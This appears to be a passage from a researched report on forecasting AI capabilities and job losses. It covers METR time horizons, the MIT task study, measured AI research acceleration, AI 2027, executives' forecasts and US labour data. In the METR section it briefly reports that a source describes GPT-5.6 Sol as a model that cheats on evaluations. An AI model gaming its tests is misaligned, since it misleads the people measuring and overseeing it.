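Here *T* is the time a person needs for the task, *a* reflects the system's general ability, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success, where log T = a ÷ b. If a system completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks, its time horizon is four hours at 50 per cent success and one hour at 80 per cent.

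A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person four hours; the system usually finishes them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and some are much easier for the system than others. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks around that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

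### Extrapolating to a month of work

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to a summary of the original paper on emptysqua.re. That is between ten and eleven doublings in six years, or about one every seven months. A main author of the paper, writing for METR, considers this rate of growth one of its two most important results. The other is the year the trend reaches one-month tasks (167 working hours), which the paper put at 2030.

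METR (2026) revised the measurements in January, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Some of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. With the new set, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and that for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although neither model had changed. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks.

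In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had a horizon of 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. METR then tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, so METR stopped giving precise figures above 16 hours. In June it could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes as a model that cheats.

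The table shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and had a horizon of one hour on the revised tasks. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 7.4 doublings. The last column starts instead from 16 hours in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so only 3.4 doublings remain.

| Doubling time | One-month task, starting from 2025 | Horizon expected in April 2026 | One-month task, starting from 2026 |
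|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | February 2029 | 4 hours | January 2028 |
| 131 days | October 2027 | 9 hours | June 2027 |
| 89 days | December 2026 | 24 hours | February 2027 |

The lower end of Mythos Preview's interval is 8.5 hours, so the original rate was too slow for this period, but either of the faster rates fits. If the fastest rate were right, the best systems would now be reaching one-month tasks, but METR's tasks are too short to test this. On this evidence, the forecast for 2030 looks too late. Someone who trusted the original trend in early 2025 would have correctly expected AI to complete longer tasks, but would have been wrong about the date by two or three years.

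The faster rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes much of it to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it became a large part. The post therefore forecast a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. Readers pointed out that the trend at 80 per cent success already looked slower. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's horizon at that level at about four hours.

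### Why an eight-hour horizon does not automate an eight-hour job

METR itself warns against reading the horizon as a measure of which jobs machines can do. An employer can rarely hand a task to an AI that succeeds 50 per cent of the time, because somebody has to find out which results are wrong. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, checking the AI's result takes one hour, and the person does the task from scratch whenever the AI has failed. The person then spends an average of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 hours per task, a saving of a quarter. If checking takes two hours, the AI saves no time. At 98 per cent success and one hour of checking, the average falls to about 65 minutes.

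Some work is worth automating only if AI can do it with at least 98 per cent reliability. METR cannot say how long a task AI can complete that reliably, because measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require about 300 varied tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty. The paper adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation, because a system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

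The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work. They contain all the necessary information, have a result that a computer can score, and involve no colleagues or customers. METR's professionals start with little context, like a new employee or a freelancer, so someone who knows the project may need much less time. AI systems did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

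Finally, nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found similar rates of growth in other fields but very different levels. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for tasks done by looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter. A system with a five-hour horizon in programming could therefore have a horizon of three to eight minutes in operating an ordinary website. One estimate put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. At seven months per doubling, a 100-fold gap is a lag of nearly four years, so a single date for "all work" hides large differences between fields even if they all improve at the same rate.

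### Disputes over the graph

Critics have questioned the measurements as well as their interpretation. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calculates that METR had only about three successful human attempts per task in its main set, mostly by people in its staff's professional network. METR paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, though it also paid bonuses for success and for the fastest time. About a third of the tasks in the collection METR drew on had public solutions, which models may have seen in training. When METR tested problems from its own software, its engineers solved them 5 to 18 times faster than the hired professionals.

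The usual reply is that a constant error in the task times changes the level of the graph but not its slope. If every task really takes an expert a tenth of the stated time, the horizon is ten times too long, or 3.3 doublings. Correcting for this delays the date when AI can complete one-month tasks by 23 months at the original doubling rate and by about ten months at the fastest. METR's author also argues that errors in individual timings matter little, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000.

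Witkin answers that the error may grow with the length of the task, because experts may save little time on a two-minute problem and a great deal on a long one. Suppose tasks estimated at one hour do take an expert an hour, but tasks estimated at 16 hours take only four. A model that advances from the first group to the second appears to have gained four doublings but has gained only two, so the true doubling time is twice the estimate. This is the best of the objections. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has raised a version of it, warning that badly estimated long tasks could distort the acceleration seen in 2025.

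The criticism of METR's graph does not justify Witkin's conclusion that it tells us almost nothing. A forum post pointed out that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from many different tests, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. One of Witkin's readers noted that some critics had expected the exponential trend to appear only in software, but METR later found it in other fields. The graph is good evidence that AI is improving rapidly, though it gives little support to forecast dates that depend on whether a horizon is 8 hours or 50.

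In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after the Mythos result, the psychologist Gary Marcus mainly objects that a 50 per cent success standard ignores reliability, which has always been the chief weakness of these systems. Marcus also credits much of the recent progress to conventional tools around the model, such as programs that run and check its code. The source of the progress matters for explaining the trend, but an employer will not mind which part of the system did the work.

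### Crashing waves or rising tides

In April 2026 Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT published *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study of a much wider range of work, which they revised in July. They took their tasks from O*NET, the American database of occupations that Frey and Osborne had used. They had GPT-4 select tasks on which a language model might save at least a tenth of the time, which excluded purely physical work. The final set contained 6,648 tasks from nearly every kind of occupation. They wrote up to two concrete examples of each task, and five of 41 language models answered each example in no more than 700 words.

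People with experience of the work then judged more than 60,000 answers on a scale from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would receive them. A score of 7 meant that the manager could use the answer without changes, 8 that it matched an average worker's, and 9 that it was better. Across all the models, 60 per cent of answers scored at least 7, about 50 per cent scored at least 8, and 27 per cent scored 9. The share scoring at least 7 ranged from 50 per cent in legal work to 69 per cent in installation, maintenance and repair. The latter figure covers only the text-based part of those jobs, so it is weak evidence about the jobs as a whole.

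Making a task ten times longer reduced the success rate by only six or seven percentage points. When the researchers fitted METR's data in the same way, the curve was four times as steep. The table compares their curve with one that has METR's slope and passes through the same point, 60 per cent success on tasks of about three hours.

| Time a person needs | Success in the MIT study | With METR's slope |
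|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 72% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 49% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 31% |

If AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, AI improves like a crashing wave, going from failing at nearly all eight-hour tasks to completing nearly all of them within a few years. If the curve is flat, AI improves like a rising tide, getting a little better each year at tasks of every length. Mertens and colleagues found that newer models had shifted the whole curve upwards. On tasks that take an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

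These results also show why a doubling time can be misleading. In this study, the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, slightly faster than METR's fastest rate. But success falls so slowly as tasks get longer that doubling the length lowers it by only about two percentage points. Each doubling therefore represents a small improvement, and the researchers prefer to report the gain in success itself, which was 8 to 10 points a year. At that pace, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

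If this continues, the best models will give usable answers on 88 to 97 per cent of such tasks by 2030, depending on task length. They will match an average worker on 85 to 96 per cent and do better than one on 78 to 91 per cent. By 2035, they might match an average worker on nearly all of them. The researchers consider these dates the early end of the likely range, because companies may not be able to keep increasing their computing power at the same rate.

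The researchers tested several explanations for the difference from METR. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope. Errors in workers' estimates of how long a task takes would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to account for the gap. Looking at each model separately did not explain it either. They concluded that the kind of task probably matters most, since a program with a hidden bug either works or fails, while a manager can accept many different versions of a report.

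The way the study tested and judged the models may also have affected the result. It turned both ten-minute emails and week-long projects into prompts that contained everything the model needed and called for answers an evaluator could read in a few minutes. This left out gathering information, working with files and asking colleagues follow-up questions, which take up much of a long project. Someone reading an answer can also miss a mistake that running a program would expose. The flat curve is good evidence that language models write acceptable text for many occupations, but weaker evidence that they can complete 40-hour projects about as reliably as one-hour ones.

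### Tests on paid work

OpenAI designed GDPval to bring testing closer to what employers pay for. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied realistic tasks, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing, and other experts compared the AI's work with a human professional's. GPT-5.2 matched the experts within months of the test's release in September 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). The economic effects were still muted in early 2026, although employers should have been able to automate much of this work by then if matching experts on such tasks were enough to replace them. Epoch AI concluded that the test had failed as an early sign of automation.

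The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, gave nearly the opposite impression. It consists of 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed, including product animations, building plans and video games, which took almost 30 hours each on average. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent produced work that a client would accept on only 2.5 per cent of the projects. That score is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. But on GDPval, the best model of the same autumn came close to the experts. The contrast shows how much AI's performance depends on whether it must deliver a single document or a whole project.

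The writer of Epoch AI's article tried the same thing on a small scale, by giving AI agents three tasks from his own job.

| Task | Result in early 2026 | Even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Worked, but gave wrong results and lacked features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from survey data, with two rounds of comments | So many small errors that rewriting was easier | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
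| Move a finished article to two websites | Copied the text, but invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

Moving the article takes him about two hours and is the dullest of the three tasks, but it is the one the agents did worst. He does not expect to lose his job when they can do all three, because he would spend the time saved on other tasks that AI cannot yet do. People who reduce a job to one task, and then predict when AI will do that task, will tend to give too early a date for the whole job.

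OpenAI has since published a more systematic record from inside the company. Its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents completed real research tasks without help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25 per cent when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Work that looked finished could still contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

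Fitting a logistic curve through the two points for each month gives a rough time horizon for AI doing real research. At 50 per cent success, it rose from about 50 minutes in March to just over two hours in October, doubling about every five months, which is about as fast as METR's graph would suggest. At 80 per cent success, it hardly rose, from about 13 minutes to 16, but this estimate is much less certain because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the table.

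The horizons on real tasks are far below METR's. In the spring, Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours on test tasks, eight times the October figure for real tasks. Naam, a technology writer, finds a larger gap when he compares 80 per cent horizons. He estimates the horizon for real tasks at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for vague instructions and broken tools, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argues that the gap is growing. The October figures support this for highly reliable work, but the tasks changed as well as the models. Researchers who trust an agent more will give it harder problems, which lowers its success rate even as it improves.

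### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

Forecasts that use a constant doubling time assume that researchers will keep improving AI at the same speed. If AI makes researchers faster, the doubling time shortens and a straight extrapolation gives a date that is too late. The best evidence on this comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks in the late summer and autumn of 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff.

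METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

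The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and including models from other companies reduced it to 1.4. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the evidence could show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it hard to say by how much.

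Employees' estimates of their own productivity are a poor guide to the company's overall gain. In informal polls reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If they were right, a twelvefold gain for individuals produced only a twofold gain for the company. Some of the difference is probably exaggeration, and some arises because researchers must still choose which experiments are worth running and wait for the results.

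At OpenAI the acceleration was smaller. Its best models gained 16.4 points a year on the company's version of the index from August 2025, about 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the whole field, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Staff also said that people still supplied most of the main ideas behind the newest models. In September OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents working alone failed at most four-to-eight-hour tasks a month later, so the claim must depend heavily on the words "under human direction" in OpenAI's definition.

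METR has also begun to measure cost, which time horizons do not include. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement, with the agent cheaper below that budget and the person cheaper above it. METR tested this measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours for each 1 per cent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the six AI models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5 per cent. Stronger models have come out since, but the result shows that an agent can be cheaper than a person for small improvements before it can compete on large ones.

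### The record of AI 2027

The most influential forecast based on time horizons is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company in early 2027, then takes over AI research, and far surpasses people by the end of that year. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read it.

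The scenario's date depends on each doubling of the time horizon taking less time than the last. This is reasonable, since people can work on a problem for as long as it takes, and a machine that matched them would have no fixed limit either. But a small change in how quickly the doublings shorten has a large effect on the date. If the first doubling takes four months and each one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months. If each takes only 2 per cent less, this takes 200 months, or nearly 17 years. METR's author notes that in the group's later model, this one assumption can move the date of fully automated programming from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for choosing its value.

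So far the forecast has done better on the speed of research than on the length of tasks. The blogger TheZvi calculates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the doubling of speed METR found at Anthropic came several months earlier than in the scenario. The doubling surprised many people who follow the subject closely, including METR's team. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026.

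The group's 2025 chart forecast that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take them more than a year. The tasks in METR's tests are too short to check this. Naam calculates that, for real research at OpenAI and Google, the chart overstated the length of task AI can complete with 80 per cent success by a factor of more than 100. A factor of 100 is between six and seven doublings, which would take less than two years at METR's fastest rate but almost four at its original rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the group based its chart on METR's kind of task and warned that real work might lag behind.

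The scenario's most important events are not due until 2027, so nobody can give it a final score yet. Others have since made similar forecasts from newer data. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extended Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If he is right, research at one company will be close to fully automated while AI still cannot reliably do household tasks such as tidying a living room. That would confirm a date for the work that AI companies measure most closely, but not for most other occupations.

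## Forecasts of white-collar job loss in 2025 and 2026

The most widely quoted recent forecasts about jobs came from the heads of AI companies, who usually gave a deadline without citing a measured trend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AI would automate most office tasks within 18 months. American unemployment has since fallen slightly, but young people in the occupations most exposed to AI have found it harder to get hired.

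### What the company leaders predicted

According to Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei said AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent in "the next one to five years", or some time between May 2026 and May 2030. This wording is Axios's summary of an interview. In the closest direct quotation, Amodei describes a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10 per cent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs".

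Amodei repeated the one-to-five-year range on television that November, but has since changed his emphasis more than once. Lichtenberg (2026) traces the changes in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath — yet*. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI automated 90 per cent of a job, people would do the other 10 per cent and become ten times as productive. In June he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

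The version from May is reassuring only if demand grows enormously. A firm whose staff become ten times as productive must sell ten times as much to keep them all. If its sales triple, it needs only 30 per cent of its staff.

Down To Earth's *The AI sword is falling on young job seekers* suggests that AI leaders softened their forecasts because their companies were preparing to sell shares. This explanation fits Amodei poorly, because he returned to a gloomier forecast five months before Anthropic sold shares in November 2026.

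The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes Suleyman as saying that most tasks done at a computer by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff "will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, so by August 2027 at the latest. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had said that his company and others would probably have an AI that year that could work as "a sort of mid-level engineer". Jim Farley, the head of Ford, said in June 2025 that AI could eliminate half of American white-collar jobs within a decade. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have also predicted that jobs will disappear, but their best-known predictions have no date.

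In his television interview, Amodei came closest to describing a trend. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* reports his view that AI had gone from the level of a smart high-school student to nearly the level of a smart college student in about two years. This gives a rough rate of progress, but not the level at which an employer would stop hiring graduates. Suleyman expected other office work to follow software, where he thought the change was already happening. METR's results make this a risky assumption, because AI's time horizon for operating a computer through its screen was far shorter than its time horizon for programming.

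In November 2026 the American labour force was 170.5 million, of whom 6.9 million were unemployed. Amodei's figure of 10 to 20 per cent unemployment would mean about 10 million to 27 million more people out of work. To reach even 10 per cent by May 2030, the number of unemployed would have to rise by roughly 240,000 every month. It rose faster than that in the recession of 2008 and 2009, so such an increase is possible, but it has not begun.

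### The Senate estimate of 97 million jobs

In October 2025 Democratic staff on the US Senate's labour committee, working for Senator Bernie Sanders, estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years, equal to more than 60 per cent of payroll jobs in 2023. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) reports that Democrats were making the threat to workers central to their case in the debate over regulating AI.

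*The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff, estimates how many workers technology could displace in each occupation. The staff took 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations from O*NET and asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, whether technology could within ten years automate each task fully, partly, only with a person involved, or not at all. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones. They then converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced and multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation.

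Suppose an occupation has two core tasks and one supplemental task. The model rates one core task fully automatable (1), the other not automatable (0) and the supplemental task partly automatable (0.5). With core tasks weighted double, the score is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 0.5) ÷ 5, or 50 per cent, so an occupation with a million workers would lose 500,000 jobs. The numerical values are invented because the staff did not publish theirs.

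The staff set the ten-year date in their question to the model and did not calculate it from the speed of progress, the price of machines or the rate at which firms adopt them. The last step also assumes that automating a given share of the tasks removes the same share of the workers. Frey and Osborne's critics had already shown how much such estimates depend on the method used to convert tasks into jobs, but the staff did not test other methods.

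Estimates of exposure to AI also depend on how tasks are weighted. In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated how long workers spend on each O*NET task, using surveys of how often they do it and a language model's judgements of which tasks take longer. Under the two-to-one weighting that the Senate staff used, AI could affect 44 per cent of a massage therapist's tasks, such as keeping records and planning treatment, but those tasks take up only 16 per cent of the therapist's time. Weighting tasks by time changed 11 of the 25 occupations on the list of the most exposed.

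The estimate also depends heavily on robots. The report lists the 20 occupations that would lose the most jobs, 32 million in total. About half of those losses are in mainly physical work, including the jobs of 89 per cent of fast-food workers and 61 per cent of cleaners. Given the state of household robots, these losses would require much faster progress than those among accountants. The staff acknowledged that nobody knows what will happen and that their analysis had all the limitations of ChatGPT, but the report's title gives the figure of nearly 100 million without these caveats.

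They supported their estimate with the forecasts by Amodei, Farley and Musk, and put Axios's summary of Amodei's warning in quotation marks as if the words were his own. They also listed large companies that were investing in AI and cutting staff, which does not show that one caused the other. UPS, for instance, was planning to deliver fewer parcels for Amazon when it announced 20,000 job cuts. JPMorgan Chase gave a more useful figure, expecting its operations staff to shrink by about 10 per cent over five years while its business grew by more than 25 per cent.

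The report called for a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, and laws requiring large companies to give workers at least 20 per cent of their shares and 45 per cent of their board seats. Leontief had also wanted shorter hours and a wider distribution of income from machines. The report's case for these policies begins with the gap between productivity and pay since 1973, so they can be judged without the figure of 97 million.

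### Reporting laws and official scenarios

Other politicians responded by asking for better data. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make large companies report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. New York State had already added a question about automation to the form that employers file before mass layoffs. Reports like these would help, but a company can blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway, or avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. The reports would also miss most of the effect if firms stopped creating junior jobs.

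Anthropic has turned the warning from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, into policy proposals. *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) starts with detecting disruption as it develops. For the most severe case, *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests new taxes and ways of sharing the revenue, possibly including a basic income. In 2025 Amodei proposed taking about 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue, which Axios said could raise trillions of dollars. At that rate, raising $1 trillion a year would require AI companies to have annual revenue of about $33 trillion, more than the American economy now produces in a year.

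Official economic bodies have mostly avoided forecasting a date for mass job loss. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI would affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and that roughly half of those might benefit. The estimate measures exposure to AI and includes no dates. In June 2025 economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of three possible paths for income per person: it might rise a little faster than before, shoot up without limit, or fall to zero because humans had gone extinct. They considered the first path by far the most likely. A range this wide gives a government little help in planning for 2030.

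### Economists' own estimates

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest forecasts in 2024. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, summarise it as an extra 0.07 percentage points a year of growth in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. His calculation multiplies four numbers:

gain over ten years = share of work exposed × share worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of costs

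With his inputs, the gain is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57, or about 0.7 per cent. The 0.23 came from research on computer vision, and the 0.27 from experiments with early language models. Both could be much too low for the systems of 2026. If AI could affect half of all work, 80 per cent of that was worth automating, the saving was 50 per cent and the 0.57 stayed the same, the gain would be 11 per cent over ten years, or about 1.1 points a year.

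Acemoglu argues that many of the exposed tasks are worth little or hard to automate reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel were more optimistic about adoption and how many tasks would be profitable to automate, and estimated gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. At the other extreme, Anton Korinek has modelled an economy after full automation in which productivity could grow by more than 18 per cent a year. These estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about how much work machines will do.

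Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked the same questions of 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 people with a record of very accurate forecasting, and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The economists on average saw a 61 per cent chance of at least moderate AI progress by 2030, which the survey defined as including robots that wash dishes as fast as people. Yet the median forecast in every group was economic growth of only 2.5 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent in standard forecasts. The economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population and past experience with new technologies.

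The researchers then asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this a chance of about 14 per cent. If it happened, they expected economic growth of 3.5 per cent a year and a fall in the share of adults working or looking for work from 62 per cent to 55 per cent by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. Under Amodei's lower figure, about the same number of people would lose work, but 20 years earlier.

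The survey also found that experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so better measurements of AI's abilities would leave much of the dispute unresolved. Among the economists, 72 per cent supported retraining for workers affected by AI, 37 per cent supported a universal basic income and 14 per cent supported a job guarantee. The public liked all three policies.

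In September 2026 Anthropic's economists published a model that connects the low and high forecasts. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, divide workers into those in knowledge work, which AI can affect, and everyone else. When AI automates tasks, some knowledge workers must look for jobs in the other group. Unemployment rises because changing occupation takes time. The table gives the results for 2030, using figures from the paper, from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) and from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

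| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks for which people use AI | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Change in knowledge-work employment | Small | −4% | More than −20% |
| Unemployment | Almost unchanged | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |
| Workers' share of income (now 60%) | 59% | 56% | 45% |

In the extreme scenario, knowledge workers earn 11.5 per cent less than they would without AI, while other workers earn 34 per cent more because demand for physical work rises. Output is about a third higher, but workers receive a much smaller share of it, so their total income hardly changes.

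The extreme scenario is the only one in Anthropic's model that reaches the range the company's chief executive gave, and it would probably require AI systems that improve their successors. The researchers attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also leave out rapid progress in robots and the further layoffs that follow when unemployed people spend less, both of which could make unemployment worse. Some economists who reviewed the model, however, doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

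In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will come more slowly because they depend on how fast people and organisations adapt. A bank that wants AI to approve loans, for example, has to change its procedures, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. This is a good argument against assuming that companies will adopt AI as soon as it can do the work. The argument is weaker for new companies, which can organise themselves around AI from the start and may take customers from slower rivals.

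### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is already displacing workers comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used payroll records covering millions of American workers to compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI, before and after companies began using generative AI widely in late 2022. By mid-2025, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other groups. Employment among older workers in the same occupations showed no similar decline.

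The 13 per cent decline is relative to the comparison group, so it doesn't mean that 13 per cent of these young people lost their jobs. Employment could, for example, have risen from 100 to 108 in the comparison group and fallen from 100 to 94 in the exposed one. If the relative decline continued at the same rate, relative employment would halve by about 2036, six years after the end of Amodei's range. The comparison with his forecast is only rough, because nobody publishes a count of entry-level white-collar jobs.

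The researchers compared workers within the same firms, so a general slump at one company can't easily explain the result. But other causes could have affected particular occupations within firms. Technology companies had hired many programmers during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI had caused the decline, one would expect firms that used it to have cut back more. This is the strongest evidence against the Stanford explanation, but it is not decisive, because a firm might also hire fewer graduates if it expects to use AI later.

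Karger and colleagues summarise two American studies that found only limited effects of AI overall. Martha Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable. The other study found that employment had grown more slowly since late 2022 in the sectors most exposed to AI, but that wages there had not fallen.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reported in July 2026 that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. But he found that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had weakened over the past year. An earlier Anthropic study, as summarised by Digital Applied (2026), estimated a 14 per cent fall in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 found such jobs, though the result was barely statistically significant.

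Hiring can weaken while unemployment among workers exposed to AI stays steady. Statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked as an accountant does not count as an unemployed accountant, and a graduate who takes a café job does not count as unemployed at all. Hiring figures are therefore a better guide to entry-level jobs than occupational unemployment rates.

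### Jobs and AI use at the end of 2026

American unemployment fell from 4.5 per cent in November 2025 to 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*. Employers had 1.09 vacancies for every unemployed person, and new claims for unemployment benefit were at their lowest in more than 57 years. Garicano points out in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off* that the October rate of 4.1 per cent was lower than at any time between February 1970 and September 1999.

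The low rate partly reflects a smaller workforce. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* reports that the labour force shrank by about 1.04 million people in a year, a decline economists link to retirement and tighter immigration. If those people had all stayed in the labour force and failed to find work, unemployment would be about 4.6 per cent, still less than half of Amodei's lower figure. The number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job also fell in November, which suggests that the unemployment rate is not missing a large rise in discouraged workers.

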